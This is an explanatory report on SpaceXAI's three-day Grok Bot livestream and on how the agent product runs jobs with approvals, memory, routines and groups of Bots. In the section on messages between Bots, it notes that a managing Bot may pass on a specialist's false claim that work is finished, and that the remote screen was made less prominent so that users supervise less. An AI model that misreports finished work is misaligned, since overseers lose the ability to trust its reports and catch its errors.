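# SpaceXAI's three-day livestream to build a company with Grok

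## What did SpaceXAI announce, and why?

Grok Bot Galaxy was a three-day event that SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, held in San Francisco and online from 15 to 17 September 2026. SpaceXAI announced that three of its staff would try to build a company from nothing, live, using the division's new AI agents for every part of the work. The event also promoted a product that was then five weeks old.

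Grok is SpaceXAI's family of AI models, and also the chatbot that runs on them. Grok Bot is the company's agent product for office work. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. A customer creates one or more agents, which SpaceXAI calls Bots, and assigns them jobs by chat message. The Bots work on a remote computer and check in when something needs a person's approval. The beta opened on 11 August 2026. The launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026), described the Bots as "AI teammates you can give real work to".

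### The announcement

Sawyer Merritt, who posts news of Musk's companies on X, spread word of the event on 10 September. Basenor's *SpaceXAI to Livestream Building a Company From Scratch With Grok Bot* (2026), published on the blog of a shop for Tesla accessories, quotes the statement he relayed. In it, the SpaceXAI team promised to use Grok Bot "for every part of the build", from the first ideas and product development to engineering and deployment.

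On its Grok Bot event page at Luma, an event-listing site, SpaceXAI asked, "Can three people build a company in three days?" The three, Matt Palmer, Lauren Tan and Roshan Sadanani, would start with an idea and a blank slate, write a business plan, decide on features and do the engineering, while viewers followed along from 8:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. *SpaceX AI team to livestream how it uses Grok to build businesses* (Sunil, 2026) gives those hours as Pacific time. Basenor gave the in-person venue as The Howard, at 661 Howard Street in San Francisco.

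Alongside the build, SpaceXAI scheduled eleven guest sessions on how engineers, product managers, founders, salespeople, support staff and marketers could use Grok Bot. These took up 14 of the programme's 28½ hours. One listing, allai.events' *Grok Bot for Product Managers* (2026), advertised live demonstrations and hands-on practice with Kevin Niparko on the first afternoon. The sessions were about viewers' own companies, and SpaceXAI told people who registered that they would learn to use Grok Bot "across every stage of your business".

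SpaceXAI left unclear whether the goal was to build a company or only a product. Its opening question is about a company, but its next paragraph has the three presenters setting out to build "a product from scratch". A product can be just a working piece of software, whereas a company ordinarily needs customers, a way to charge them, and someone responsible for its accounts and contracts. A team could therefore finish a product in three days without having started on a company. SpaceXAI did not name the product in advance, and it did not state on the event page what would count as having built a company.

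### What reporters added

Several accounts of the plan went further than SpaceXAI had. The News International's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX AI team to build a company live using Grok* (2026) went furthest, telling readers they would watch a company being built with "no script" and with an AI agent as the founders' "only employee". Neither phrase is in SpaceXAI's event description or in the statement that Merritt relayed. The article was also published with an editing note still in it about which keyword to put in the headline, so it is a weak source for anything that no one else reported. The "only employee" line is misleading because the presenters were SpaceXAI employees with colleagues on hand, and Grok Bot lets users create as many agents as they want.

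Other additions were milder. SpaceXAI spoke of turning "a concept into a reality", which Sunil changed to turning concepts into operational businesses, a much bigger promise. The Russian report *SpaceXAI за три дня создаст компанию с нуля при помощи Grok* (Jin, 2026) described the event as an unusual three-day experiment. Basenor called it one of the most public stress tests of AI agents so far, and took the question to be whether agents could build something that a customer would pay for. That is a reasonable question, but SpaceXAI had not promised to answer it.

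Basenor also expected a new model, Grok 4.7, to reach general release on 12 September, in time to power the build. Grok 4.7 seems to have come out later, since *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the launch on 21 September, four days after the event closed. It is therefore uncertain which model the presenters' Bots ran on. When Grok Bot launched in August, Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* noted that SpaceXAI did not appear to disclose the models behind the product.

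### From xAI to SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI began as xAI, Musk's AI company, which bought the social network X in March 2025. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, which put Grok, X and the satellite internet service Starlink under one owner ahead of a public share offering. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's stated reason for the purchase was to put data centres in orbit, where he believed they would avoid the cost of the electricity and other resources that AI systems consume on Earth.

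Reorganisation continued after the merger. In March, after many staff had gradually left, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Fortune (2026) compared this to an earlier overhaul at Tesla. Wikipedia's *SpaceXAI* dates the new division to 6 May. In July, the xAI account on X announced the new name, which Moon (2026) reported on the 7th in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

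After the event, Musk said he would rename the division again, to SpaceXSI. On 4 October a user on X asked him about the new name, and he replied "Yes, we will make that change", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The new initials follow President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Musk gave no timetable, and the division's X account still used the old name when Reuters published.

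### Catching up with the help of Cursor

Musk's remark in March was about how he had built the company. A month later, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported problems with the product. According to people familiar with the matter, some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools did the job better. Some xAI staff were writing code with Claude, the model of its competitor Anthropic. This was awkward for xAI because it was trying to persuade other businesses to code with Grok.

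The gamble in Bloomberg's headline was Cursor, an AI coding company legally named Anysphere. A partnership in April gave SpaceX the right to acquire it, and in June, days after going public, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* described this as reportedly the largest purchase of a startup on record, and noted that much of the Fortune 500 already used Cursor's tools. The deal closed in August, though accounts of the day differ slightly. Basenor put the closing before Grok Bot's release on the 11th, while The American Bazaar reported it on the 14th.

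Cursor brought data as well as customers. Its coding data first went into Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released in July and described as trained alongside Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at the time. The Next Web also reports that SpaceXAI built Grok 4.5 with Cursor. Sunil, citing Business Insider, names the same model and quotes Cursor on the "trillions of tokens" of its data used in the training (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes). The News International implied that the data first went into Grok 4.6, released in August, but it seems to have confused the two releases. Grok 4.5 was also the first model Cursor had worked on that was not meant for software engineering alone, which makes it a plausible starting point for a move from programmers' work to everyone else's.

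Both sides of the merger were already making that move. The Next Web had reported in July that Cursor was developing a general office agent, codenamed Sand, to compete with Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. Grok Bot entered the same market in August, and Constellation Research considered it the first product of the combination of xAI and Cursor. ClawBeat's *How we built Grok Bot in a month* (2026) summarizes an interview with Roman Ugarte, who led the work at SpaceXAI, and gives a somewhat different history. In that account, a small team went from the first idea to a working internal product in four weeks and launched it to the public three weeks later. The team chose to write it from scratch instead of adding it to Cursor's platform. Both accounts can be true if Constellation was referring to the business and Ugarte to the code. Cursor did help sell Grok Bot, since two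 of the three subscriptions that gave access to the beta were Cursor's.

The purchase also put some of Cursor's appeal at risk. Developers had chosen it partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used, as Ehsan (2026) observed in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* when SpaceX retired the Cursor name in December. That neutrality depended on the cooperation of rival laboratories. At the end of August, two weeks before the livestream announcement, The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had cut SpaceX's Cursor access over concerns about contracts. This gave SpaceXAI another reason to show customers that its own products could support every part of a business.

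### The push for business customers

SpaceX had told investors to expect a very large AI business. In the filing for its share offering, it said AI made up 93% of its total addressable market, meaning all the spending it could in principle compete for. Fortune (2026) put the AI portion at $26.5 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States, and cited an estimate that xAI made up 71% of SpaceX's valuation. The source of that estimate hoped most investors had given the filing's AI projections no weight. Musk has since gone further. He expects AI to bring in 99% of SpaceX's revenue in the coming years, according to *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026). On the day Grok Bot launched, The Next Web reported a much nearer target in *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September*. The livestream took place in September.

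Income on that scale has to come largely from companies. SpaceXAI already earned some from them, but by renting out computing capacity rather than through Grok. In July it released Grok 4.5 and a tool that lets small businesses set up an AI to answer their phones. The Information took these releases as signs that the company was also "still trying to build a regular AI business", and judged it late in both fields. Grok Bot continued that effort. The Star's *SpaceXAI unveils Grok bot to work like a team of AI agents* (2026) called it Musk's latest bid to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI, and The Next Web described it as his response to having fallen behind in agents. Constellation Research, which had noted how much of SpaceX's second-quarter earnings call was about enterprise technology, treated Grok Bot as part of the same push into that market.

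Grok Bot's price fits a product for professional users. At launch, SpaceXAI admitted people who already paid for SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra or Cursor Teams Premium, and put large organisations on a waiting list. Constellation Research gave a starting price of $120 a month. By the time of the livestream, Basenor listed prices of up to $200 a month for Grok Bot on its own and $120 a month for each seat in a business account, so Constellation's figure was probably the price of a team seat. On the last day of the event, Merritt reported that SpaceXAI would give a free month, worth $200, to new users who were active in the livestream's chat that afternoon.

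The offer was part of a sales campaign, and Grok Bot Galaxy was the campaign's largest event. On 3 September, students at Iowa State University could bring their laptops to a *GrokBot Build Night* that included a SpaceXAI stream. SGInnovate's *Grok Bot Meetup Singapore* (2026) advertised a gathering on 4 September, with credits so that everyone could try the product there. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot Galaxy*, the web page for the largest event, also emphasises using the product, and visitors are to learn how to customise their Bots for their role and department.

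None of this makes the build a sham, since companies commonly use their own products in public to sell them. SpaceXAI also had a particular reason to do so. Bloomberg had reported in April that its staff avoided Grok, but SpaceXAI wrote in its launch post that Grok Bot had begun as an internal prototype which "took off across the company", with teams creating Bots for sales, marketing campaigns, office operations and bug fixes. The evidence for this change consists of SpaceXAI's own description and testimonials from employees identified by first name and department. The livestream would at least let outsiders watch three employees work with Grok Bot for three days.

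### Macrohard, the same ambition in a stronger form

Musk had a more radical version of the idea before Grok Bot existed. Macrohard, an xAI project whose name plays on Microsoft's, aims to build software that can emulate an entire company. Musk presented it to staff as one of xAI's main lines of work, alongside the main Grok model, a coding model, and Imagine, which makes images and video. The team planned to do this through computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs through the same windows, menus and buttons as a human worker. The reasoning is that in some firms nearly all the work is done on a screen, so a system that could do whatever people do at a screen could, in principle, do nearly everything such a firm does.

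Grok Bot uses a similar method. It signs in to apps and websites as a person would, and the Bots in a group can divide a job among themselves. SpaceXAI has said the product began as an internal prototype that colleagues took up, and Ugarte's account of a small team starting from scratch also suggests that it did not grow out of Macrohard. The similarities could still lead a reader to see Grok Bot as an early piece of Macrohard, and the livestream as its first public trial. Both projects aim to have agents do all of a company's work, not just its programming.

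Macrohard and Grok Bot Galaxy differ in the role they give people. Emulating a company, as Macrohard proposes, means that software does everyone's work, including deciding what to make and whether it is good enough to sell. Under the plan announced for Grok Bot Galaxy, Palmer, Tan and Sadanani were to make those decisions. They would bring the idea, then settle the plan and the features with Grok Bot's help. The product is also designed to be used with someone in that role, since a Bot is supposed to stop and ask before it does anything consequential. Even a complete success in September would have supported a more modest claim than Macrohard's, that three people with agents can do what used to take a larger staff.

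## How does Grok Bot carry out a job?

A job in Grok Bot starts with a chat message and ends with something the user can check, such as a report, a draft email or an updated record. In between, a Bot works on a remote machine, called the cloud computer, and stops for approval before some steps. In one example from SpaceXAI's launch post, which uses most of the product's parts, an engineering Bot reproduces a software bug, files a ticket and hands the fix to a second Bot, which does the debugging. The example is only one line long, but the product's manuals are detailed enough to follow such a job from start to finish. SpaceXAI put the first of them online on launch day, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). The company has revised them several times since, and some features in the later versions did not exist at the time of the livestream.

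### From a bug report to a fix

The user first creates the engineering Bot with one message that sets out its job, its sources and the actions that need approval. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, the fullest of the manuals, recommends a narrow role such as Bug Reproduction over a "General Helper", because a narrow role guides the Bot and makes its saved knowledge easier to reuse. The user also gives the Bot access to an issue tracker, where a software team lists known faults, and to a staging environment, a private copy of the product where tests cannot affect customers.

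Then the user types the request. SpaceXAI's *Use cases*, a set of sample prompts from launch day, includes one for this job. With it, the user tells the Bot to read a bug report, "reproduce it in staging using a fresh test account", and return the exact steps that trigger the fault, the expected and actual behaviour, screenshots, browser and operating system details, and any relevant technical messages. If possible, the Bot should add a minimal test case, the smallest example that still shows the fault. It must not use real customers' data. The prompt does not mention a ticket or a second Bot, so a user who wanted the whole sequence from the launch post would have to ask for those steps too.

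On the cloud computer, the Bot opens the staging site and reaches a login page. According to an early version of SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps*, the Bot then hands over to the user, who opens the remote screen, enters the password or security code, and tells the Bot to continue. The browser stays signed in, so the user usually does this once per site. SpaceXAI was still describing this manual method in October, so the presenters in September probably signed in by hand. By November, SpaceXAI had added a way to fill in saved passwords without showing them to the Bot.

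Once inside, the Bot clicks through the product, following the bug report until the fault appears, and saves its screenshots and notes. The user can close the laptop while the Bot works. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes several ways to check on the Bot. Its avatar moves differently when it is working, waiting or stuck, and hovering over the avatar shows the current action. A side panel shows the remote screen, which the user can expand to full size and take control of.

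Filing the ticket changes a record that other people rely on, so the Bot may stop here for approval. According to the October version of SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions*, this depends on the tool, the risk of the action and any review rules the customer has switched on. SpaceXAI advises users to add rules that make a Bot ask before it sends, publishes, deletes or buys anything, or changes a live system. The request for approval can appear in the chat as a card. For an email, the card shows the finished message above buttons to send or discard it.

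Grok Bot might therefore create a ticket in an internal tracker without pausing, but it should pause before releasing a fix to customers. Whether it pauses depends largely on how the user words the request. Cursor says in *Grok Bot use cases* that it deliberately ends all its sample prompts at a point of review. In the sales prompt, for instance, the user asks for a list of contacts and draft messages but tells the Bot not to send the messages.

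The engineering Bot then messages the debugging Bot, which starts work on the fix. SpaceXAI's example ends there, but the debugging Bot would presumably return a proposed code change, which an engineer could accept or reject. For any consequential job, Cursor recommends asking a Bot to list separately what it found, what it assumed, what it has already done, what awaits approval and what it could not settle. A user who is told only that the problem is "fixed" can't easily tell these apart.

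Analytics Vidhya's *Getting Started with Grok Bot* describes an outside test of something close to the first half of this job. The tester planned to have a Bot reproduce bugs, but the bug tracker was empty, so the tester asked it to find some instead. The Bot used the live application while reading its source code, and found four real bugs. In one, removing a character from a game wiped the quest log. Another was a security hole, because the application would run any code typed in as a character's name. This is good evidence that a Bot can investigate a small program by using it and reading its code at the same time. But the test covered only one application, and we don't know how many bugs the Bot missed.

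### Using websites without a programming interface

Many online services have an application programming interface, or API, that lets other programs send them commands. Grok Bot uses these APIs through add-ons, which SpaceXAI has called connectors, plugins and apps at different times. If the Bot has a connector for an issue tracker, for example, it can create a ticket with a direct command. Otherwise, it opens the tracker in its browser, finds the right form, fills it in and submits it, as a person would.

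This second method, computer use, lets the product do many more jobs, because plenty of business software has no usable API. An agent limited to APIs has to leave the last steps to its user. In the launch post, a product employee named Roman, presumably Ugarte, described the appeal as the difference between work that is 90% done and work that is 100% done. For example, a Bot that can operate a sales database's website can enter a draft there itself, so nobody has to copy it from a chat window.

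It is also the less reliable method, and Cursor and SpaceXAI both tell users to choose a connector where one exists. A website can block automated visitors, end the session or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep them out. The Bot is supposed to hand these steps to the user instead of working around them. Some sites also refuse traffic from cloud computers, as SpaceXAI had acknowledged in its *Frequently asked questions* by November. Any of these obstacles makes an unattended job wait for a person.

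By November, SpaceXAI was telling users that the Gmail connector handled only one mailbox at a time. In August, however, Claire Vo had reviewed the product for Lenny's Newsletter in *Grok Bot + Grok 4.6* and liked being able to connect all her accounts to one Bot. She has four email addresses and seven workspaces on Slack, the office messaging service, and found that most rival products assume one of each.

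The cloud computer can also become unreachable. The user can then rebuild it from the last saved data, but may lose very recent changes. Updates keep files and logins but remove any software a Bot has installed. Cursor therefore tells users to keep important work in the computer's permanent workspace folder or attach it to the conversation.

### One computer for each user

SpaceXAI has given conflicting descriptions of the cloud computer. In the launch post, it wrote that the Bots share one. Three weeks later, it wrote in the design post and in *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), both published the same day, that each Bot has its own.

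The manuals confirm that all the Bots on one user's account share a cloud computer, on which each Bot has its own screen. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot* described this setup on launch day, as did Cursor's *Grok Bot* on 2 September, the day before the two conflicting posts. The October and November manuals agree. The Bots can work at the same time, like people using separate monitors on one machine under the same login, but they see the same files and use the same open accounts.

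SpaceXAI probably used the looser wording, "its own computer", to explain that a Bot does not take over the user's computer, as some other agents do. The phrase is accurate in that sense, but misleading if readers take it to mean that other Bots cannot access the same computer.

Sharing makes the bug example convenient. After the user has signed in to the staging site once, the debugging Bot can use the same session and open the screenshots that the engineering Bot saved. But a user cannot keep a password or file from one Bot by giving it only to another. Deleting a Bot also leaves its files and logins on the computer.

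Different users' computers are strictly separate. If Palmer, Tan and Sadanani each used their own account in September, their Bots would have worked on three machines with separate files and could have exchanged work only through outside services, such as a code repository or a shared drive.

### Memory

Between jobs, a Bot keeps stable preferences, important facts and summaries of its earlier work. It does not reread every old message. For example, the engineering Bot might keep the team's preferred ticket layout so the user does not have to explain it again.

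Each Bot has its own memory, although the Bots share a computer. SpaceXAI's designers reasoned that a legal Bot may need the history of a dispute and a finance Bot years of accounts, and that a combined memory would make it harder to give each the information it needs. They therefore attached memory to the individual Bot and tools to the whole account. In the bug example, the debugging Bot has what the engineering Bot learned only if the engineering Bot put it in the handoff message, the ticket or a shared file.

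A stored fact can also go out of date. If the team moves its staging site, a Bot may keep using the old address until someone corrects it. Cursor advises users to leave facts that change in their original source and have the Bot look them up again before an important decision. A user can also ask a Bot to remember never to send outside messages without approval, but Cursor recommends backing such limits with enforced approvals instead of relying on memory alone.

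### Learning a routine by watching

SpaceXAI presented learning by demonstration as one of Grok Bot's main attractions. In the launch post, a user asks a Bot to follow along during a job, and the Bot records the steps, accepts corrections and does the job alone the next time. A sales employee named Bennett wrote that he had shown a Bot a workflow once and now "fully trust[s] it to run forever", without reviewing the results.

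Cursor's manual describes a more cautious process. The user selects "Teach a task" and does the work in the cloud computer's browser while Grok Bot records the visible activity, without sound, for up to ten minutes. It then drafts a skill, a reusable set of instructions, from the recording. The user adds rules for decisions, failures and approvals, and tests the skill on something harmless. The user should wait until after this test to create a routine, which sets when one Bot runs the skill.

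The extra steps are there because a demonstration usually covers one case in which everything went well. Someone who shows a Bot how to file an expense has not shown it what to do when two receipts match the same payment, or when the finance site fails to load. Bennett's approach could work for a simple task that rarely changes, but it would leave him unaware of errors in anything else. SpaceXAI was also introducing the teaching feature gradually, and according to the October manual, some users would not yet have it.

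A routine can start at a set time or in response to an event. One of Cursor's examples would automate the bug job. Whenever a message in a customer-complaints channel contains a ticket link and the phrase "needs repro", the Bot reproduces the problem in staging and posts its findings.

Routines can go wrong when no one is watching. A trigger that responds to every new message will start useless work and use up the customer's allowance. If a data source is missing, a Bot may rely on old figures unless it has been instructed to report the failure. Testing a routine is also risky because a test run performs real work and can change real files. A routine can also stall while waiting for approval. By November, approval requests from work that began without the user expired after about half an hour, so a job that needed approval at 2 a.m. would probably get no further before morning.

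### Messages between Bots, and the chief of staff

When one Bot messages another, the second wakes, handles the request and can reply later. The user can see the exchange in the conversation. For work with several stages, the user can put two to six Bots in a group chat. The Bots either decide among themselves who should respond or follow the user's assignments. In one of Cursor's examples, a researcher Bot gathers sources, a writer Bot drafts an announcement and a reviewer Bot checks the draft against the sources.

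Cursor recommends giving each stage a single owner because Bots that pass work around in parallel tend to duplicate it. A Bot can send only text to a group, so the engineering Bot would have to send a screenshot of the bug directly to the debugging Bot. If the user halts a job, the Bots stop but don't undo what they have already done.

SpaceXAI caps an account at roughly 50 Bots. With even a dozen, a user could spend much of the day passing messages between them. Some early users dealt with this by creating a chief of staff, a Bot that assigns work to specialist Bots and reports on all of them. SpaceXAI's staff often use the same arrangement, with specialists for the inbox, expenses, recruiting, bug fixes and operations. The designers considered dashboards and assignment boards for managing groups of Bots, but left them out because each gave the user more coordinating to do.

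SpaceXAI's launch-day sample prompts also include a chief of staff, but that Bot only reads the user's messages, calendar and meeting notes and produces a daily digest, with a source for each item. A team that copied this prompt would get a useful summary, but not a manager for its other Bots.

A managing Bot adds another way for mistakes to go unnoticed. In an exchange that SpaceXAI used to illustrate the design, a Bot contacts three specialist Bots and tells the user that everything is on track, with "No blockers". The user sees this summary instead of the specialists' work. If a specialist has wrongly reported a task as finished, the summary will probably repeat the error, because it relies on the specialists' reports.

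SpaceXAI tried several positions for the remote screen and found that people supervised the Bot more when the screen was more prominent, so the designers made it less prominent. This makes it easier to delegate work, but also easier to miss when the Bot goes wrong. SpaceXAI was much stricter when it first used Grok Bot for its own customer support. Staff initially limited the Bot to internal notes and approved every action that would change a record, as SpaceXAI (2026) explained on 22 September. They later recorded each run in detail so that they could find where it had gone wrong.

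### Seven weeks from first code to launch

Roman Ugarte, who led growth at Cursor before he helped create Grok Bot, described its development in an interview on Lenny's Podcast. According to the episode's page on Lenny's Newsletter, the team went from its first line of code to the public launch in seven weeks. The launch was on 11 August, so the team wrote its first code in late June, about twelve weeks before the livestream began.

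Based on these dates, colleagues outside the small team had a working product for only about three weeks before SpaceXAI published their testimonials in the launch post. Bennett's trust that a workflow would "run forever" was probably based on no more than those three weeks of experience.

The team personally introduced nearly 300 of the first users to the product, according to the podcast page. According to Summify's automated summary of the conversation, the number was 200 to 300 and the sessions took about two weeks. During the sessions, the team saw where people became confused and first noticed the chief of staff arrangement. One user, a coffee shop owner, asked questions about running a business that exposed assumptions the developers had been unaware of.

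According to the same summary, Ugarte credited the product's success to two early decisions. The team ran everything in the cloud, so jobs could continue when the user's machine was off, and it gave the agents a computer separate from the user's. The team also drew on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that had shown what a model could do with broad access to tools. OpenClaw was designed to run mainly on the user's own machine, so moving to the cloud was a significant change.

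Ugarte's claim that the team built Grok Bot from scratch applies best to the app that people see. Users sign in with a Cursor account, the Bots' computers run in Cursor's cloud, and Cursor's systems hold the logins for connected services, so the team did not have to build all the underlying systems. The account of the seven weeks also comes from the product's maker, on a show whose host discloses that he may invest in the companies discussed.

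### Which models did the work?

A Bot uses an AI model to interpret requests and choose each action. Constellation Research noted at launch that SpaceXAI had not named the model. Users also could not choose which model to use, which Vo, who enjoys adjusting her agents, counted among the product's limitations.

Grok 4.6 is the model Grok Bot will most likely use in September. SpaceXAI (2026) released it on 12 August, the day after Grok Bot, with a particular focus on agents that work for long periods. SpaceXAI also meant it to stay on task over many steps, 9to5Mac (2026) reported the same day. On the day Grok Bot launched, Musk wrote on X that he would widen its test after fixing its early problems and releasing Grok 4.6, according to the Chinese report *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI* (龙, 2026). His decision to wait for Grok 4.6 suggests that the Bots will use it.

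In Vo's blind tests, Grok 4.6 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and beat two Anthropic models, which suggests it was a strong model to build on. Her personal judgment made up 70% of each score, so the ranking reflects what she values in her own work.

SpaceXAI released the model's successor, Grok 4.7, to the public on 21 September. The company described it as its most powerful model for coding and office work, and said it was twice as fast as comparable models at half the price. As employees, the presenters could have had early access, but SpaceXAI has not said that they did.

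In October, Musk announced that Grok Bot would not depend on Grok models but would use whichever model suited the task, *Grok Bot* (Rakt, 2026) reported on the 14th. Musk's examples were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. By 12 November, SpaceXAI's FAQ confirmed that Grok Bot picks a model for each task, from SpaceXAI or an outside supplier, and that the choice can change from one request to the next. The FAQ names Opus 5.5. Users cannot see which model handled a request.

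That makes Grok Bot's performance a poor measure of how good Grok is. If a Bot does well in November, an Anthropic model may be responsible. There is less uncertainty about the September event, because nothing SpaceXAI had published by then suggested that Grok Bot used outside models, but viewers had no way to check.

### The version used in September

The presenters had the beta, in which each Bot belonged to one person. SpaceXAI had made some additions since launch, including closer links with X on 29 August and access for large organisations on 3 September. A user could run several Bots, connect them to office software and set up routines. In the public product, colleagues could not talk to the same Bot and build on a shared memory.

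On 28 September, eleven days after the event closed, Team Bots made it possible to share a Bot with a whole team. A user gives the Bot the files, apps and knowledge it needs, and everyone on the team works from the same context. This would have suited three people starting a company together. Without it, each presenter's Bots would have had only the information supplied by that presenter or by that presenter's other Bots. SpaceXAI's staff may have had an early version, but no public account of the event mentions one.

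Grok Bot left beta on 2 November. In *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), SpaceXAI extended shared Bots to Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls, and said they could notice unfinished work and offer to do it. It also said Bots were now faster and more reliable in the browser, and better at complex work such as writing documents and building presentations. A new company needs all of this, but the presenters had only the earlier, weaker version in September.

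## What happened during the three days?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a news report, transcript or attendee's account of what Palmer, Tan and Sadanani built or whether they finished it. SpaceXAI has put recordings of the event online. The best-documented part of the event is the programme, which SpaceXAI published in advance.

### The programme

The Grok Bot page on Luma lists eleven guest sessions to be led by the presenters' colleagues. Most are named after jobs at a software company.

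| Day | Time (Pacific) | Session | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 9:00–10:00 | Grok Bot 101 | An introduction to the product |
| | 12:30–2:00 | Engineering | Writing and repairing software |
| | 2:30–4:00 | Product managers | Deciding what a product should do and what to build first |
| | 4:30–5:30 | Founders | Starting and running a company |
| 16 September | 9:00–10:30 | Sales engineering | Demonstrating a product and answering buyers' technical questions |
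| | 12:30–2:00 | Sales | Negotiating and closing deals |
| | 2:30–3:30 | SDRs (sales development representatives) | Finding and contacting possible customers |
| | 4:00–5:00 | Customer support | Solving customers' problems |
| 17 September | 9:00–10:30 | Marketing operations | Running the software and data behind advertising campaigns |
| | 12:30–1:30 | Post-sales | Setting up new customers and keeping them |
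| | 2:30–4:00 | Marketing | Making a product known |

SpaceXAI said little in advance about what Bots would do in each session. The product managers' listing at allai.events described only "a practical way to run more of the PM job through chat". The sample messages in SpaceXAI's design post, published twelve days before the event, are more specific, but they illustrate the interface and are not results. In them, an engineering Bot has reproduced a checkout crash and written a ticket for it. A sales Bot has drafted eight introductions, which stay in the customer database until the user sends them. Another, doing post-sales work, has noticed that a customer is "wobbling" and drafted a message to check in. A marketing Bot reports that a launch post is live and has 200 views.

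The guest sessions left 14½ hours of the broadcast for the build. The longest gap between sessions was two and a half hours, on the first morning, and several gaps were only 30 minutes. The presenters could have kept working off camera while their colleagues were on air.

Their Bots could also have worked overnight, so even someone who watched the whole livestream could have missed much of the work. Between the first morning and the last evening, the livestream was on air for 28½ hours and off air for 29. SpaceXAI promoted overnight use. Grok's launch text on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new products, suggests having Bots contact possible customers overnight. An engineer on the Grok Bot team also described his Bots working while he slept, in an X article archived by The Code.

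The same engineer credited one colleague, Lauren Tan (@poteto), with more than 2,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in a month, or over 60 a day. This suggests that at least one of the three presenters was far more practised with Grok Bot than an ordinary founder would be. However, the count comes from a teammate who was promoting the product, and it doesn't measure how large or useful the changes were.

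### Stages of founding a company that had no session

The programme follows the departments of an established software company more closely than the steps of starting one. A three-person company on its second day has no sales development representatives and probably little or no marketing operations. It needs to register as a legal entity, open a bank account, keep accounts, agree terms with its customers and, if it grows, hire. None of the eleven sessions is about incorporation, finance, legal work or hiring, although the hour for founders may have touched on them.

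SpaceXAI does market Grok Bot for some of this work. The Product Hunt text mentions sorting expenses and scheduling a day of job interviews. In the design post, one Bot is chasing a missing Uber receipt and another has found three candidates for a job. SpaceXAI may simply have chosen the sessions to suit the audience it wanted, since most sessions match departments a business customer would already have.

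Palmer, Tan and Sadanani may also have registered a company or opened its accounts during the build, but SpaceXAI's descriptions of the event and its recordings do not show whether they did.

### Audience and offers

On the last day, SpaceXAI offered a free month to new users who were active in the livestream's chat. Basenor reported that existing Grok Bot users would get a usage reset, which presumably restored the allowance they had used. Basenor thought the offers were meant to increase participation. They would also make a busy chat poor evidence of interest in the build, because some people would have been there for the free month.

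There seem to be no public viewing figures or published reactions from viewers. The allai.events listing shows zero attendees for the product managers' session, but that number probably includes only people who signed up through that site.

### The recordings and the missing result

SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Galaxy page now offers recordings of the individual sessions and the full days. It describes the event as "live demos and hands-on build sessions with the team behind the product". The text does not mention a company, a finished product or the three presenters. It invites visitors to create a Bot, run workflows and meet the team.

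This leaves the main facts about the build undocumented in writing:

- what product the presenters chose, and whether they deployed it
- whether anyone outside SpaceXAI used it or paid for it
- what failed, and where a person had to correct or finish a Bot's work
- whether they formed a company, and whether it still exists

Before the event, Basenor told readers to check afterwards whether the product was real and whether outside customers could use it. Basenor's only update, on 17 September, was about the offers.

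The silence is not good evidence of success or failure. SpaceXAI had an obvious reason to advertise a working company, and critics had just as much reason to publicise a build that collapsed publicly, but neither seems to have done so. Someone who watched the full-day recordings could probably answer the questions about the product and see some of the interventions, but couldn't tell whether a company survived, because the recordings end on 17 September.

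## How much could the livestream prove?

The claim that a team built a company "with Grok" can mean at least four things: that Grok took part at every stage, that it did most of the work, that it did the work better or more cheaply than the alternatives, or that the resulting business is viable. A team could establish one of these without the others. For example, good engineers could build a profitable company while using Grok only to edit their emails.

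Cursor ran into this ambiguity in January 2026, before SpaceX bought it. Wilson Lin, a Cursor employee, had hundreds of agents write a web browser from scratch in a week. They produced over a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) cite it as a demonstration that left unclear what it was measuring. They considered it strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, and weaker evidence that the product met professional standards.

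### What each claim would need

The closest SpaceXAI came to a promise was that Grok would take part at every stage, which Sunil described as running from the first line of code to helping customers succeed. Viewers could check this by listing the stages and looking for a Bot doing real work at each, at least for the stages the presenters reach on camera during the three days. But the claim is weak, because drafting even one paragraph of a business plan would count as taking part in the planning.

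Whether Grok did most of the work depends on how one counts work. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) uses the ratio of human steps to agent steps. This ratio is easy to calculate from a complete record, but a Bot can make hundreds of clicks while a person makes the one decision that determines whether the product sells.

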